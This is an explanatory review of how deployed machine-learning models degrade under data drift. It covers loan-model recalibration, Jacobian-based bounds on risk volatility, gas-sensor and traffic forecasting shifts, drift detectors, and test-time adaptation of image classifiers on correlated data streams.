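Recalibration cut the average calibration error by 26 percent but raised volatility by 32 percent. Nearly all the extra volatility must come from calibration, because recalibration leaves the ranking of borrowers almost unchanged. According to Rahman and Tabassum, this happens because a flexible curve fitted to one year's loans follows that year's peculiarities, which differ from the next year's.

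Last year's default rate can also be a poor guide to this year's. *The Challenger* (2025), which uses a different selection of Lending Club loans, reports that the default rate was 2.96 percentage points higher in 2018 than in 2017, and 5.06 points lower in 2019 than in 2017. A model that matched the 2017 rate and was never updated would have been off by about 3 points in 2018 and 5 in 2019. Recalibrating it each year to the previous year's rate would have left the 2018 error the same and increased the 2019 error to about 8 points.

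How often this happens depends on the autocorrelation, $\varphi$. Suppose the yearly default rate follows an autoregressive process with normal shocks, the static model always predicts the long-run average, and the recalibrated model predicts last year's rate. Recalibration then reduces the average size of the error only if $\varphi$ is above 0.5, and the average yearly change in that size only if $\varphi$ is above about 0.77. At $\varphi = 0.6$, the average error falls by 11 percent while its yearly change grows by 7 percent. The loan results show the same combination more strongly, so a changing default rate is probably only part of the explanation.

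The first recalibration may have contributed as well. A cost of 9 implies that Rahman and Tabassum recalibrated for every year including 2010. The 2010 recalibration would have used loans from 2009 that the model had been trained on. Models usually do better on their training data than on new data, so that correction could easily have been wrong.

### Smoother but no better

Volatility counts improvements as instability. The loan figures allow a rough separation of improvements from changes for the worse, if downside volatility includes a change in either of the two measures only when that measure gets worse. Over the eight yearly steps, the static model's changes for the worse total 0.156 and its improvements 0.101. It regained nearly two-thirds of what it lost, so its decline was not steady. With yearly retraining, the changes for the worse total 0.110 and the improvements 0.137.

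Yearly retraining had the lowest downside volatility but not the lowest volatility overall, because more than half of the movement in its performance was improvement. Each new model learned from recent loans, which helps when neighbouring years resemble each other, and the growing supply of data probably helped too.

The triggered policy's lead in overall volatility is less impressive than it looks. Rahman and Tabassum also report a version of the policy with one recalibration instead of two. The second recalibration reduced volatility from 0.035 to 0.029 but left downside volatility the same, so the reduction came only from removing improvements. It also raised the mean calibration error from 0.026 to 0.032, so a lender would have little reason to recalibrate a second time.

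The triggered policy also benefited from hindsight. Rahman and Tabassum tried 69 pairs of drift thresholds on the same nine years, got 23 distinct results, and chose the least volatile one within a cost limit. Because it was selected from 23 results, its low volatility is probably partly luck. At 0.029, it is only slightly below the 0.031 of yearly retraining, which had no such tuning.

A measure of stability can take direction into account. A 2024 competition run by the lender Home Credit scored models on their weekly Gini, which is twice the AUC minus one. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) describes the score's two penalties, which are 88 times the weekly rate of any decline and half the standard deviation of the results around the trend. A Gini that falls by 0.001 a week therefore lowers the score by 0.088, while a rise at the same rate brings no penalty.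 Rahman and Tabassum's measure would rate the two as equally volatile.

### When a trigger reacts too late

Triggered updating relies on the change that set off the alarm lasting long enough for an update to help. In the persistent version of the retailer example, where a bad week is followed by another with probability 0.8, a fix that takes effect four weeks after the first bad week arrives during the same bad spell 41 percent of the time. If the probability is 0.5, this falls to 6 percent.

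Poenaru-Olaru (2026), in *Monitoring and Maintaining Machine Learning Models Against Concept Drift*, tested retraining models only when a drift detector raised an alarm, using 16 records of processor and memory use at the bank ING. This required 50 to 67 percent fewer retrainings than a monthly schedule. Forecasts were less accurate for eight of the records, more accurate for seven, and equally accurate for one. The largest loss of accuracy, 19.2 percent, was on a machine whose workload changed suddenly and briefly. After each alarm, the detector paused until it had gathered enough new data, so it missed further changes. Poenaru-Olaru suggests retraining on a fixed schedule for records like this one and using the detector for the rest.

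The same experiments included frozen models. Most models of processor use had fairly constant errors with occasional jumps, while errors rose gradually in five of the eight models of memory use. Models of the same type therefore aged differently even within one bank.

Frequent retraining doesn't always stop the decline either. Víquez Segura retrained the avocado models twice, at twelve-week intervals, and their errors mostly still rose after each update. The random forest did worst after its second retraining. Zanotti (2025), in *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, found that less frequent retraining often made forecasts more stable. Stability here means that successive forecasts for the same date differ little, so stable forecasts can still be consistently wrong.

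### Nine years in random order

Rahman and Tabassum used a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty in volatility. They drew nine years at random from the original nine, allowing repeats, calculated the volatility of the new sequence, and did this 1,000 times. This keeps the loans from each year together but puts the years in random order. Volatility depends on that order, so the procedure changes the quantity it is supposed to measure.

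If a score falls by one point a year for nine years, its volatility is 1. Resampling places distant years next to each other, which raises the average change between neighbouring years to 2.96 points. The interval would therefore be centred near three times the true value. If a score instead alternated between high and low, resampling would make it look steadier than it was.

The loan results resemble the first case. The static model's actual volatility, 0.0321, lies below its 95 percent interval of 0.033 to 0.078, so at most one in 40 resampled sequences was as smooth as the real one. The other three policies' volatilities are near the bottom of their intervals. We would expect this if neighbouring years resemble each other, either because of a trend or because conditions persist. Shuffling removed the runs of failures from Goseva-Popstojanova and Hamill's software tests in the same way.

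Other evidence also suggests a lasting change in Lending Club's business. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) compared each year's loans with those of 2008. Its cumulative drift score reached 26.74 by 2018, above the alarm threshold of 20. A cumulative score can't show whether the change was gradual or came in a few jumps.

Resampling blocks of consecutive years would preserve some of their order, but nine years contain only three non-overlapping blocks of three. The four intervals overlap heavily, and Rahman and Tabassum call them exploratory. Because every policy faced the same nine years, an interval for the difference between two policies would be more useful than one for each. With so few years, even an interval for the difference would be weak evidence for ranking policies whose volatilities differ by 0.002.

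### Outcomes known too early

The experiment also gives the updating policies information that a lender would not have had. It treats every loan's outcome as known at the end of the year the loan began, so the 2015 model can learn from all the defaults among 2014's loans. But Lending Club's loans ran for three or five years, so many of those defaults had not happened by the end of 2014. A real lender would have to update from older loans or early signs of trouble, which would make both retraining and recalibration less responsive.

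Estimating a model's performance without knowing the outcomes is possible but unreliable. Víquez Segura tested a method that trains a second model to predict the first one's errors. On the avocado data, it caught only 12 to 22 percent of the bad predictions. On the taxi data, it caught at least 92 percent but wrongly flagged about two-thirds of the good ones.

The choice of loans may have created some of the measured drift. *Lending Club loan dataset for granting models* (2024), the source of Rahman and Tabassum's data, includes only loans that had been fully repaid or written off, about 60 percent of the original records. Nearly all loans from 2010 had ended by the time the records closed, but a five-year loan from 2018 could appear only if the borrower repaid it early or defaulted quickly. Because this makes the selection of borrowers in the later years unusual, a model could appear to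 age between 2015 and 2018 even if applicants and their chances of default had stayed the same.

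## Gas sensors and road traffic: why the size of a shift does not predict the damage

Rahman and Tabassum's rule for updating a loan model relied partly on a score for how much borrowers' data had shifted. Such scores can be computed without information about defaults, but they are a reliable measure of risk only if bigger shifts usually do more damage.

The size of a shift may not predict the damage because a model can be more sensitive to some inputs than to others. If a model's output is $3x_1 + 0.1x_2$, raising $x_2$ by ten units raises the output by 1, while raising $x_1$ by one unit raises it by 3. The second shift is one-tenth the size of the first but has three times the effect.

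The numbers 3 and 0.1 are the entries of the model's Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each input. In a neural network these rates depend on the input $x$, so $J_f(x)$ denotes the Jacobian of model $f$ at $x$. If the inputs move with velocity $\dot X_t$, the model's outputs change at the rate $J_f(X_t)\dot X_t$. Landers points out in *Frozen Deployment Under Drift* that the same drift can therefore be harmless for one model and harmful for another.

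### A bound on how much risk varies

*Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, Landers's 2026 paper, turns this idea into a theorem. Let $g(x)$ be the frozen model's expected loss at input $x$, and let the inputs follow random paths $X_t$ over a deployment that runs from time 0 to time $T$. The risk at time $t$ is $r(t)=\mathbb{E}[g(X_t)]$. Landers defines volatility as the variance of $r(U)$, where $U$ is a time picked at random from the deployment, whereas Rahman and Tabassum averaged yearly changes. The theorem is

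$$\mathrm{Var}(r(U)) \le \frac{\beta^2 T}{\pi^2}\int_0^T \mathbb{E}\,\|J_f(X_t)\dot X_t\|^2\,dt,$$

where $\beta$ limits how fast the loss can change relative to the model's outputs.

The proof begins with an old inequality that links a function's variance to its rate of change. Any reasonably smooth $r(t)$ is its own average plus a sum of cosine waves $a_k\cos(k\pi t/T)$ for $k = 1, 2, 3, \ldots$ Each wave adds $a_k^2/2$ to the variance and $(k\pi/T)^2a_k^2/2$ to the average squared rate of change. Since $k$ is at least 1, the variance can't exceed $T^2/\pi^2$ times the average squared rate, so

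$$\mathrm{Var}(r(U)) \le \frac{T}{\pi^2}\int_0^T r'(t)^2\,dt.$$

The chain rule then gives $r'(t)=\mathbb{E}[\nabla g(X_t)\cdot\dot X_t]$, where $\nabla g$ lists how fast the expected loss changes with each input. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so $r'(t)^2 \le \mathbb{E}[(\nabla g(X_t)\cdot\dot X_t)^2]$.

What remains is an assumption about the model and its task. Along the path, the expected loss must change at most $\beta$ times as fast as the outputs:

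$$|\nabla g(X_t)\cdot\dot X_t| \le \beta\,\|J_f(X_t)\dot X_t\|.$$

Putting this into the previous two inequalities gives the theorem. For cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, $\beta$ is 1 when there are two possible answers, but this value covers only changes in loss that come from changes in the model's output.

### Trends, reversals and jumps

Suppose the risk changes at a constant rate, by $D$ in total. Its true variance is $D^2/12$. Its rate of change is $D/T$ throughout, so the inequality between variance and rate of change gives

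$$\frac{T}{\pi^2}\cdot T\cdot\left(\frac{D}{T}\right)^2=\frac{D^2}{\pi^2},$$

which is only 22 percent too high.

The bound is much looser when changes reverse. If an error rate rises by one point a month for a year, its variance is 12 squared points and the bound is 14.6. If it instead alternates all year, rising by one point one month and falling by one point the next, the variance is only 0.08, but the bound is still 14.6. The bound depends on the speed of change, not its direction, so it is close to the actual variance only when the changes keep the same direction.

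Slow drift can matter a lot for the same reason. An increase of a tenth of a point a month is hard to notice within a quarter, but it adds up to six points in five years. If the drift rate is constant, both the true variance and the bound grow with the square of the elapsed time.

The theorem also requires smooth paths, with no jumps and a finite total of squared speed. It does not apply under the independent-shift assumption, where conditions jump at the start of every window. It also excludes continuous-time random walks, which have no finite speed at any moment. Even one abrupt change can make the bound too loose to be useful. If the risk changes by $D$ in a single day halfway through a year, the true variance is about $D^2/4$ and the bound is $37D^2$. The bound therefore can't show whether persistent drift is more dangerous than independent shifts, since it covers only persistent drift.

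### The gas-sensor test

A developer who knows which way the inputs will drift can train the model to be insensitive to movement in those directions. If $V$ is a matrix whose columns are the expected directions, directional smoothing trains the model to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\ell(f(X),Y)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\,\|J_f(X)V\|^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary training loss and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Equal smoothing penalises sensitivity in every direction, which is safer if the drift is unpredictable but also discourages the model from using informative inputs.

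Landers's main test uses *Gas Sensor Array Drift at Different Concentrations* (2013), a UCI Machine Learning Repository dataset of 13,910 measurements from 16 chemical sensors, collected over three years in ten successive batches. The task is to identify the gas from 128 inputs, eight from each sensor. As the sensors age, the same gas produces different readings.

Landers trained a small neural network on the first two batches, used the next three to choose the settings, and held out the last five as deployment data. He left out one of the six gases, toluene, because it was missing from several middle batches. Concentrations ranged from 5 to 1,000 parts per million, so he estimated and removed the effect of each gas's concentration on each input to keep it from looking like drift. He then calculated the four changes in average readings between successive batches in the first five. These changes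 span four directions out of 128, and he fixed them before looking at any deployment data.

The table gives averages over ten training runs. Loss is cross-entropy, volatility is the variance of the loss across the five deployment batches, and accuracy weights each gas equally. The two hybrids combine a strong penalty along the drift with a weak one in all other directions. Landers chose one for its low loss in batches three to five, and the other for its low volatility in the same batches among settings with at least 90 percent accuracy.

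| Training | Loss | Volatility | Loss in final batch | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.15 | 0.646 | 3.01 | 57.6% |
| Directional smoothing only | 1.24 | 0.340 | 1.95 | 68.0% |
| Equal smoothing | 1.27 | 0.021 | 1.14 | 50.3% |
| Hybrid chosen for loss | 0.99 | 0.179 | 1.49 | 66.0% |
| Hybrid chosen for stability | 0.97 | 0.043 | 1.09 | 60.0% |

A model that always gave the five gases equal probability would have a loss of 1.61. The standard model's loss was higher, even though it classified the gas correctly more than half the time, so it must have made many of its mistakes with high confidence.

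Directional smoothing cut the loss by 42 percent and had the highest accuracy. Equal smoothing almost eliminated volatility, but its model was wrong about half the time, so selecting on stability alone would have meant choosing the least accurate model in the table. The hybrids were better compromises. The one chosen for low loss remained weak on acetaldehyde, but the one chosen for stability raised accuracy on that gas from 7.3 to 37.2 percent.

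The choice of directions mattered. When Landers smoothed along ten different sets of four random directions instead, the average loss was 2.12, barely better than with no smoothing. Smoothing along one estimated direction didn't help either, with a loss of 2.16, but smoothing along two reduced the loss to 1.45. But all the training runs were tested on the same five deployment batches, so their agreement is not evidence about how other sensors would age.

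### When the direction is wrong

In an artificial test with two inputs, one carried a stable signal and the other was informative during training but drifted afterwards. Smoothing along the drifting input reduced average volatility by 93 percent. When Landers tilted the assumed direction by 20 degrees, volatility was 1.39 times as high as with the correct direction. At 90 degrees it was 29.6 times as high, presumably because the penalty then applied only to the stable input and pushed the model towards the one that drifted.

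Real drift directions can be hard to estimate in advance. Landers also tried the method on a year of air-quality readings from an Italian city, where the model predicted carbon monoxide. Directional smoothing had lower volatility than standard training in nine of ten runs when the directions were estimated from the deployment data, but in only four when they were estimated beforehand. On electricity demand in the Moroccan city of Tetouan, the advance estimate worked in eight of ten runs, but a random pair of directions worked in nine, so the improvement there probably did not come from knowing the drift.

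### When the simple bound fails

A model can be completely insensitive to drift and still have a risk that changes. Landers demonstrates this with a single input $x$ that moves steadily from 0 to 2, while the probability that the right answer is "yes" follows a fixed rule,

$$\Pr(Y=1\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1+cx)}}.$$

The rule relating $x$ to the answer never changes, so this is pure covariate shift. With $c=0$, the share of "yes" answers is the same at every $x$, and directional smoothing reduced volatility from 0.0092 to almost zero. With $c=2$, the share rises from 73 to 99 percent as $x$ moves. A smoothed model gives nearly the same prediction throughout, but its loss changes because the share of "yes" answers changes.

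At $c=2$ the average volatility was 0.0055, while the Jacobian bound allowed no more than about 0.0005. The bound failed in all 400 smoothed runs with $c$ above zero because the assumption about $\beta$ excludes changes in loss that don't come through the model's output. Landers proves a version with an extra term for these changes, and it held in every run. But a monitoring team would struggle to use this version, because calculating the term requires knowing how the right answers vary with the inputs.

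The change here was probably an improvement, because a model that leans towards "yes" has a lower loss as "yes" becomes more common. Variance does not distinguish such an improvement from harm, and neither did the volatility measure in the loan study.

### A weak warning signal

The theorem suggests monitoring movement and sensitivity together. For each block of time, Landers calculates

$$h_t=s_t^2\,G_t,$$

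where $s_t$ is the distance between the average inputs in this block and the previous one, and $G_t$ is the model's average squared sensitivity in the direction of that movement. The score is high only if the inputs are moving fast in a direction that affects the output.

He compared the score with the squared change in risk from the current block to the next, using the air-quality and electricity data. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means identical order.

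| Signal | Air quality | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Movement alone, $s_t^2$ | 0.17 | −0.34 |
| Sensitivity alone, $G_t$ | −0.10 | 0.33 |
| Score $h_t$, one block | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Score $h_t$, average of two blocks | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Score $h_t$, average of three blocks | 0.35 | 0.34 |

The score predicts better than movement alone when averaged over two or three blocks, but a correlation of 0.31 to 0.35 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in ranks. The electricity deployment lasted six months, so at most three complete three-month averages have a following month to predict. For electricity, months with more movement tended to precede smaller changes in risk, whereas drift alarms are built on the assumption that more movement precedes larger ones.

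### Nine shifts in road traffic

Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, directly tested the link between the size of a shift and the damage it does. They used Chronos-2 and TimesFM, two general-purpose forecasting models that can predict a new series without training on it. The data came from road detectors in Los Angeles (METR-LA), the San Francisco Bay Area (PEMS-BAY) and San Diego (LargeST-SD). In each place they examined three shifts: from weekdays to weekends, from peak to off-peak hours, and from one group of detectors to another.

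The main measure of severity was the Wasserstein-1 distance, the average distance that values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is measured in miles per hour for the first two datasets and in vehicles per 15 minutes for San Diego, so distances are comparable only within a dataset. The last two columns show the change in average forecast error, where a plus sign means the forecasts got worse.

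| Dataset | Shift | Distance | Chronos-2 | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Weekend | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| | Other detectors | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| Bay Area | Weekend | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| | Other detectors | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| San Diego | Weekend | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
| | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
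| | Other detectors | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

In every dataset, the shift with the greatest distance made forecasts more accurate. The largest loss of accuracy, 29 percent for Chronos-2, came on San Diego weekends, which had the smallest distance of that city's three shifts. Those weekends were also the mildest by two other measures of severity.

Averaged over the two models, the rank correlation between severity and damage was −0.47. This doesn't show that bigger shifts are safer, because off-peak traffic is easier to predict. When Bishi and colleagues measured losses relative to a plain historical average, the correlation was 0.02. With only nine shifts, a true correlation of around 0.6 could easily produce a result near zero. Bishi and colleagues also cite earlier work that found correlations above 0.6 between the same distance and forecasting loss across separate datasets. Distance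 may therefore be useful for comparing datasets but a poor guide to changes within a single deployment.

The San Diego failure occurred almost entirely on Saturdays. Chronos-2's error was 67 percent higher on Saturdays than on weekdays, but only 2 percent higher on Sundays. A weekly average that weighted each day equally would show an increase of about 10 percent. TimesFM's loss is less certain, because its 95 percent interval, based on resampling whole days, runs from −2 to 20 percent.

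### Why a large shift can be harmless

Both forecasting models standardise each stretch of past traffic. They subtract its average, divide by its standard deviation, make a forecast, and then reverse the two steps. If every past value $x$ and future value $y$ is multiplied by a positive number $a$ and increased by $b$, the forecast $f$ changes in the same way, so

$$|f(ax+b)-(ay+b)| = a\,|f(x)-y|.$$

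Adding 50 vehicles to every period gives a distance of 50 but leaves the error unchanged. If traffic halves, the distance can be large, but the error in vehicles halves and the error as a share of traffic stays the same. The choice of error measure therefore matters. In San Diego's off-peak hours, Chronos-2's error fell by 34 percent in vehicles but rose by 63 percent on a relative measure.

Landers's warning score could give a false alarm here too. When traffic rises everywhere, the forecast rises with it, so the model's output is highly sensitive to the shift even though its error stays the same.

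Standardisation explains why a large shift can be harmless, but not why San Diego's Saturdays were harmful. The correlation between distance and damage was still negative when the distance was calculated on standardised data. Such distances compare pooled values and ignore their order, which forecasts depend on. Two days with the same set of traffic counts have a distance of zero even if their busy periods come at different times.

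Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, give another example of failure on familiar data. They forecast Bay Area traffic speeds an hour ahead, using data from detectors in congestion-prone places. The average error was about 3 miles per hour overall but 11 during transitions between free-flowing and congested traffic. During these transitions, speeds soon settle near either 65 or 18 miles per hour, but the models tended to predict a speed in between. Both states are common in past traffic, and the difficulty is predicting when traffic will switch from one to the other.

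### What repaired the weekend forecasts

Bishi and colleagues then tried to fix the San Diego weekend forecasts. Some of their attempts used Graph WaveNet, a neural network they trained on local traffic.

| Method | Weekend error (vehicles per 15 minutes) |
|---|---|
| Chronos-2, unchanged | 26.1 |
| TimesFM, unchanged | 23.8 |
| Chronos-2 with test-time adaptation | 27.8 |
| Graph WaveNet, trained only on weekdays | 24.7 |
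| Graph WaveNet, standardising each stretch of traffic | 27.9 |
| Historical average | 21.6 |
| Graph WaveNet, trained only on weekends | 15.6 |
| Graph WaveNet, trained on an equally small mix of all days | 15.4 |

Test-time adaptation reduced the training loss by 13 percent on weekdays and increased it by 8 percent at weekends. Giving Chronos-2 a shorter stretch of past traffic didn't help either. An equally small sample containing only weekdays gave an error of 29.3, so the model needed examples of weekends rather than more data.

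A simpler repair is to switch methods by day of the week, since an operator always knows whether it is a weekend. Bishi and colleagues used earlier data to choose the best method for each part of the week, which was Chronos-2 for weekdays and the historical average for weekends. This reduced the error over the whole test period from 21.7 for Chronos-2 alone to 20.5, although a Graph WaveNet trained on all days reached 18.5. Switching methods this way depends on a predictable cycle, so it would not help with a faulty sensor or a new kind of customer.

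### What a drift alarm measures

Drift detectors measure only change in the data, and they can measure it poorly. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, drew 30 daily batches from the same census data as the reference sample, so there was no drift to find. The population stability index, which is common in credit scoring, compares the shares of records that fall into different ranges. At its usual threshold, it raised an alarm on all 30 days when batches had 50 records, and on fewer than two days when they had 200. Another detector gave almost no false alarms but missed nearly all the drift that Singh later added.

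A real shift in the data can improve a model's accuracy. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports that the accuracy of a model for tabular data at predicting income rose by 9.5 points when the data switched from men to women. The paper counts a shift as harmful only if accuracy falls by more than chance would explain, which is about 4.8 points for 1,280 test cases. That threshold assumes the cases are independent. If they came in groups of five that the model got right or wrong together, there would be only 256 independent chances to err, and the threshold would be about 10.8 points.

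The same shift in the data can also have different causes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded activity may fall because people are listening less, which means more of them will leave, or because a database fault has replaced some users' activity with zeros, which doesn't affect their plans. A standard method estimates the model's current performance by giving more weight to past customers who resemble the present ones. Its estimate of the F1 score was off by 0.01 when behaviour had changed and by 0.16 when the database had failed. In the second case, assuming no change would have given an error of 0.09.

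Leest and colleagues therefore recommend reproducing the observed change, including any database faults, in older data with known outcomes. This tests how the shift affects the model in use. For forecasting, *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, 2026) argues for tests built around whole events, such as a heatwave that raises demand while sensors fail. The usual robustness test adds independent noise to each reading, which can't represent an event that builds up, peaks and fades.

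When outcomes arrive in time, a company can monitor the loss itself. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes an alarm that goes off when a model's running risk exceeds its original level by more than a chosen tolerance, so a harmless shift need not trigger it. The alarm can still come late if the average covers a long period. Suppose the retailer averages its error rate over the whole deployment and tolerates a rise of one percentage point. If the rate jumps by five points after 100 good weeks, the average takes 25 more weeks to reach the limit, and most bad spells would be over by then.

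## Image classifiers that update themselves on correlated data

Test-time adaptation updates a deployed model on unlabelled data without waiting for an alarm. It often works well when test images are shuffled, but when images of the same kind arrive in runs, it can leave the model much worse than it would have been without updates. Researchers can present the same images in different orders, so these experiments isolate the effect of persistence more directly than studies of loans or sensors can.

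### Learning without labels

Many image classifiers contain batch normalisation layers. For each feature $x$ that the network computes, such a layer subtracts a mean $\mu$, divides by a standard deviation $\sigma$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$:

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta.$$

A frozen model uses the $\mu$ and $\sigma$ stored from training. The simplest kind of test-time adaptation recalculates them from the current batch, typically 64 images.

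Suppose a feature averages 10 in pictures of lorries and 0 in pictures of nine other classes. Ignoring variation within classes, a balanced batch has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, so $(x-\mu)/\sigma$ is 3 for lorries and −0.33 for everything else. If fog adds 5 to the feature in every picture, using the stored mean makes all these values 1.67 too high, and recalculating the mean removes the error.

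TENT, a widely used method from 2021, also adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to reduce the entropy of the model's predictions. If the model gives class $c$ a probability $p_c$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log p_c.$$

A 60–40 prediction between two classes has an entropy of 0.67, and a 99–1 prediction has an entropy of 0.06. Reducing entropy makes the model more confident, which tends to help when most of its predictions are already right. But a wrong prediction has the same entropy as an equally confident right one.

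Both steps go wrong when one class dominates a batch. If all 64 pictures show lorries, the recalculated mean is 10 and a lorry's normalised value falls from 3 to 0, close to the value that used to indicate some other class. Entropy minimisation then makes the model more confident in whatever it now predicts, and the model can easily become confident by predicting the same class for every picture.

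Wang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Alignment for Fully Test-Time Adaptation with Dynamic Online Data Streams*, examined the normalisation step alone. The error rate was 20 percent on a shuffled stream, where the normalised features stayed close to those of the training data, and 79 percent when images of the same class arrived in runs, where the features moved away from those of the training data. They add that successive batches dominated by different classes pull the parameters in conflicting directions.

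### The same pictures in two orders

The standard comparison comes from *NOTE* (2022), in which Gong, Jeong and colleagues used CIFAR10-C, a set of small pictures in ten classes with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog. To create correlation, they drew the order of the classes from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to one. *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction* (2026) describes a common way to do this. The stream is divided into slots, and the distribution sets the share of each class's pictures that goes into each slot. A low concentration parameter puts most of a class into a few slots. In the extreme case, each class arrives in a single block.

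The table gives error rates at a concentration of 0.1. In the CoTTA method, the model learns from a slowly changing copy of itself.

| Method | Shuffled stream | Correlated stream |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| Recalculated normalisation only | 21.6% | 73.4% |
| TENT | 18.8% | 76.4% |
| CoTTA | 17.8% | 75.5% |
| LAME | 44.1% | 36.2% |
| NOTE | 20.1% | 21.1% |

TENT's error was less than half the frozen model's on the shuffled stream and nearly double it on the correlated one. The frozen model's error is the same on both streams because it treats each picture separately, so order affects only when its errors occur. When a model updates itself, order also affects how many errors it makes.

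Only the classes are correlated in this experiment. The kind and severity of the corruption stay fixed throughout each test, so the results don't show that lasting fog is harmful. Lasting fog should help, because it gives the model time to adjust. *GoTTA be Diverse* (2026) distinguishes four settings, which combine fixed or drifting image conditions with mixed or correlated classes. Real deployments can have both drifting conditions and correlated classes. If the retailer's model updated itself this way, a week of kettle complaints could make it grant refunds too readily.

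Gong and colleagues also tested models on real sequences. KITTI consists of consecutive frames from a car's camera, to which other researchers had added artificial rain. The frozen model's error was 12.3 percent, compared with 39.6 percent for TENT and 35.4 percent for recalculated normalisation alone. On recordings of people's movements from wearable sensors, the errors were much closer, at 62.6 percent for the frozen model and 64.1 percent for TENT. These figures cover only the data's original order, so some of TENT's extra error may have causes other than that order, such as an unequal overall mix of classes.

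### Two remedies and an opposite case

NOTE is also the name of Gong and colleagues' own method, which changes both the normalisation and the choice of pictures to learn from.

Its normalisation layer compares each picture's feature mean with the stored mean and corrects only for differences too large to be chance. A mean computed from $L$ values has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{L}$, and the layer ignores differences of up to four standard errors. For example, with a stored mean of 0, $\sigma=1$ and $L=64$, the limit is 0.5. The layer therefore normalises a picture whose mean is 0.8 using a mean of 0.3, the amount by which 0.8 exceeds the limit. It treats the variance similarly, and the other pictures in the batch affect neither correction.

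The second change is a memory of 64 pictures. When the memory is full, a new picture from an under-represented class replaces a stored one from the most common class. A new picture from the most common class can only replace another of the same class, with a probability that falls as more pictures of that class arrive. The method has no labels, so it uses predicted classes. It then updates the model on the memory instead of the latest batch.

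On correlated CIFAR10-C, the new layer alone reduced the error from 42.3 to 24.6 percent, and adding the memory reduced it to 21.1 percent. Most of the gain came from the layer, which is unaffected by the order of the data. But the layer has to be in place during training, so a developer can't simply add it to a finished model. A memory that sampled evenly over time, without balancing by class, gave an error of 20.5 percent, so balancing made little difference here. On CIFAR100-C, which has a hundred classes, balancing reduced the error from 48.2 to 47.0 percent.

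LAME does better on correlated data than on shuffled data. It leaves the model's parameters unchanged and adjusts the output probabilities using similarities between the pictures in a batch. When classes come in runs, similar pictures are more likely to share a class, so the correlation probably gives LAME useful information. On correlated data, LAME's error was about a seventh lower than the frozen model's, while TENT's was nearly twice the frozen model's. On shuffled data, LAME did slightly worse than the frozen model.

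### How much a correlated batch is worth

*On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a theory of when self-updating can work. The theory describes a data stream by how much its conditions change and how strongly nearby batches depend on each other.

They measure movement by the total path variation, which adds up the Wasserstein-1 distances between successive distributions of inputs and answers:

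$$V=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}W_1(P_t,P_{t+1}).$$

To handle gradual and sudden changes together, they replace the stream with a series of steps, each with constant conditions. A new step begins whenever conditions have moved more than $\Delta/2$ from the start of the current step. The number of shifts, $K$, is then at most $2V/\Delta$, rounded up. If conditions move by 0.01 per batch for 1,000 batches, $V$ is about 10, and with $\Delta=2$ there are at most ten shifts. Like Landers's bound on how much risk varies, $V$ doesn't depend on the direction of movement, so a stream that alternates between two conditions 0.01 apart has the same $V$ but never leaves the first step.

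They measure dependence with φ-mixing. The coefficient $\phi(i)$ is the most that knowledge of the past can change the probability of any event at least $i$ steps ahead. It is zero for independent batches. Zhou and colleagues assume that it shrinks at least geometrically, so that $\phi(i)\le d^{\,i}$ for some decay parameter $d$ below 1. With $r=\sqrt d$, a correlated batch of $B$ examples has an effective size of

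$$B_{\text{eff}}=\frac{B}{C},\qquad C=1+\frac{4r}{1-r}.$$

At $r=0.5$, $C$ is 5, so a batch of 64 contains as much information as about 13 independent examples. The equivalent number of independent examples falls to about 5 at $r=0.75$ and to less than 2 at $r=0.9$.

These are worst cases, because the formula comes from an upper limit on the variance. A two-state chain like the retailer's with a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.25 satisfies the assumption at $r=0.5$, but 64 successive values from it estimate its long-run average as precisely as about 39 independent values would.

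### Recovery time and time above the target

Zhou and colleagues also study how quickly a model recovers after a shift. They measure its excess error relative to the best nearby model that training without labels could reach. The recovery complexity $\tau(\varepsilon,\delta)$ is the number of updates after which the chance of an excess error above $\varepsilon$ stays at or below $\delta$.

For a simple updating method, recovery time is at most proportional to

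$$\frac{C}{B\,a^2\,\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{\Delta+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon},$$

where $a$ measures how well the label-free update agrees with the update that true labels would give. If the agreement has no systematic error, no method that relies on such updates can improve on this by more than the logarithmic factor. Halving the agreement makes recovery about four times as long. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation of a one-parameter model, recovery took 19 updates at $a=0.2$ and 77 at $a=0.1$. Reducing the batch from 16 examples to 4 had much the same effect, with a recovery time of 82 updates.

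If the model recovers within $\tau$ updates on every step of the staircase, the share of time it spends above the error target is at most

$$\delta+\frac{(K+1)\,\tau}{T}.$$

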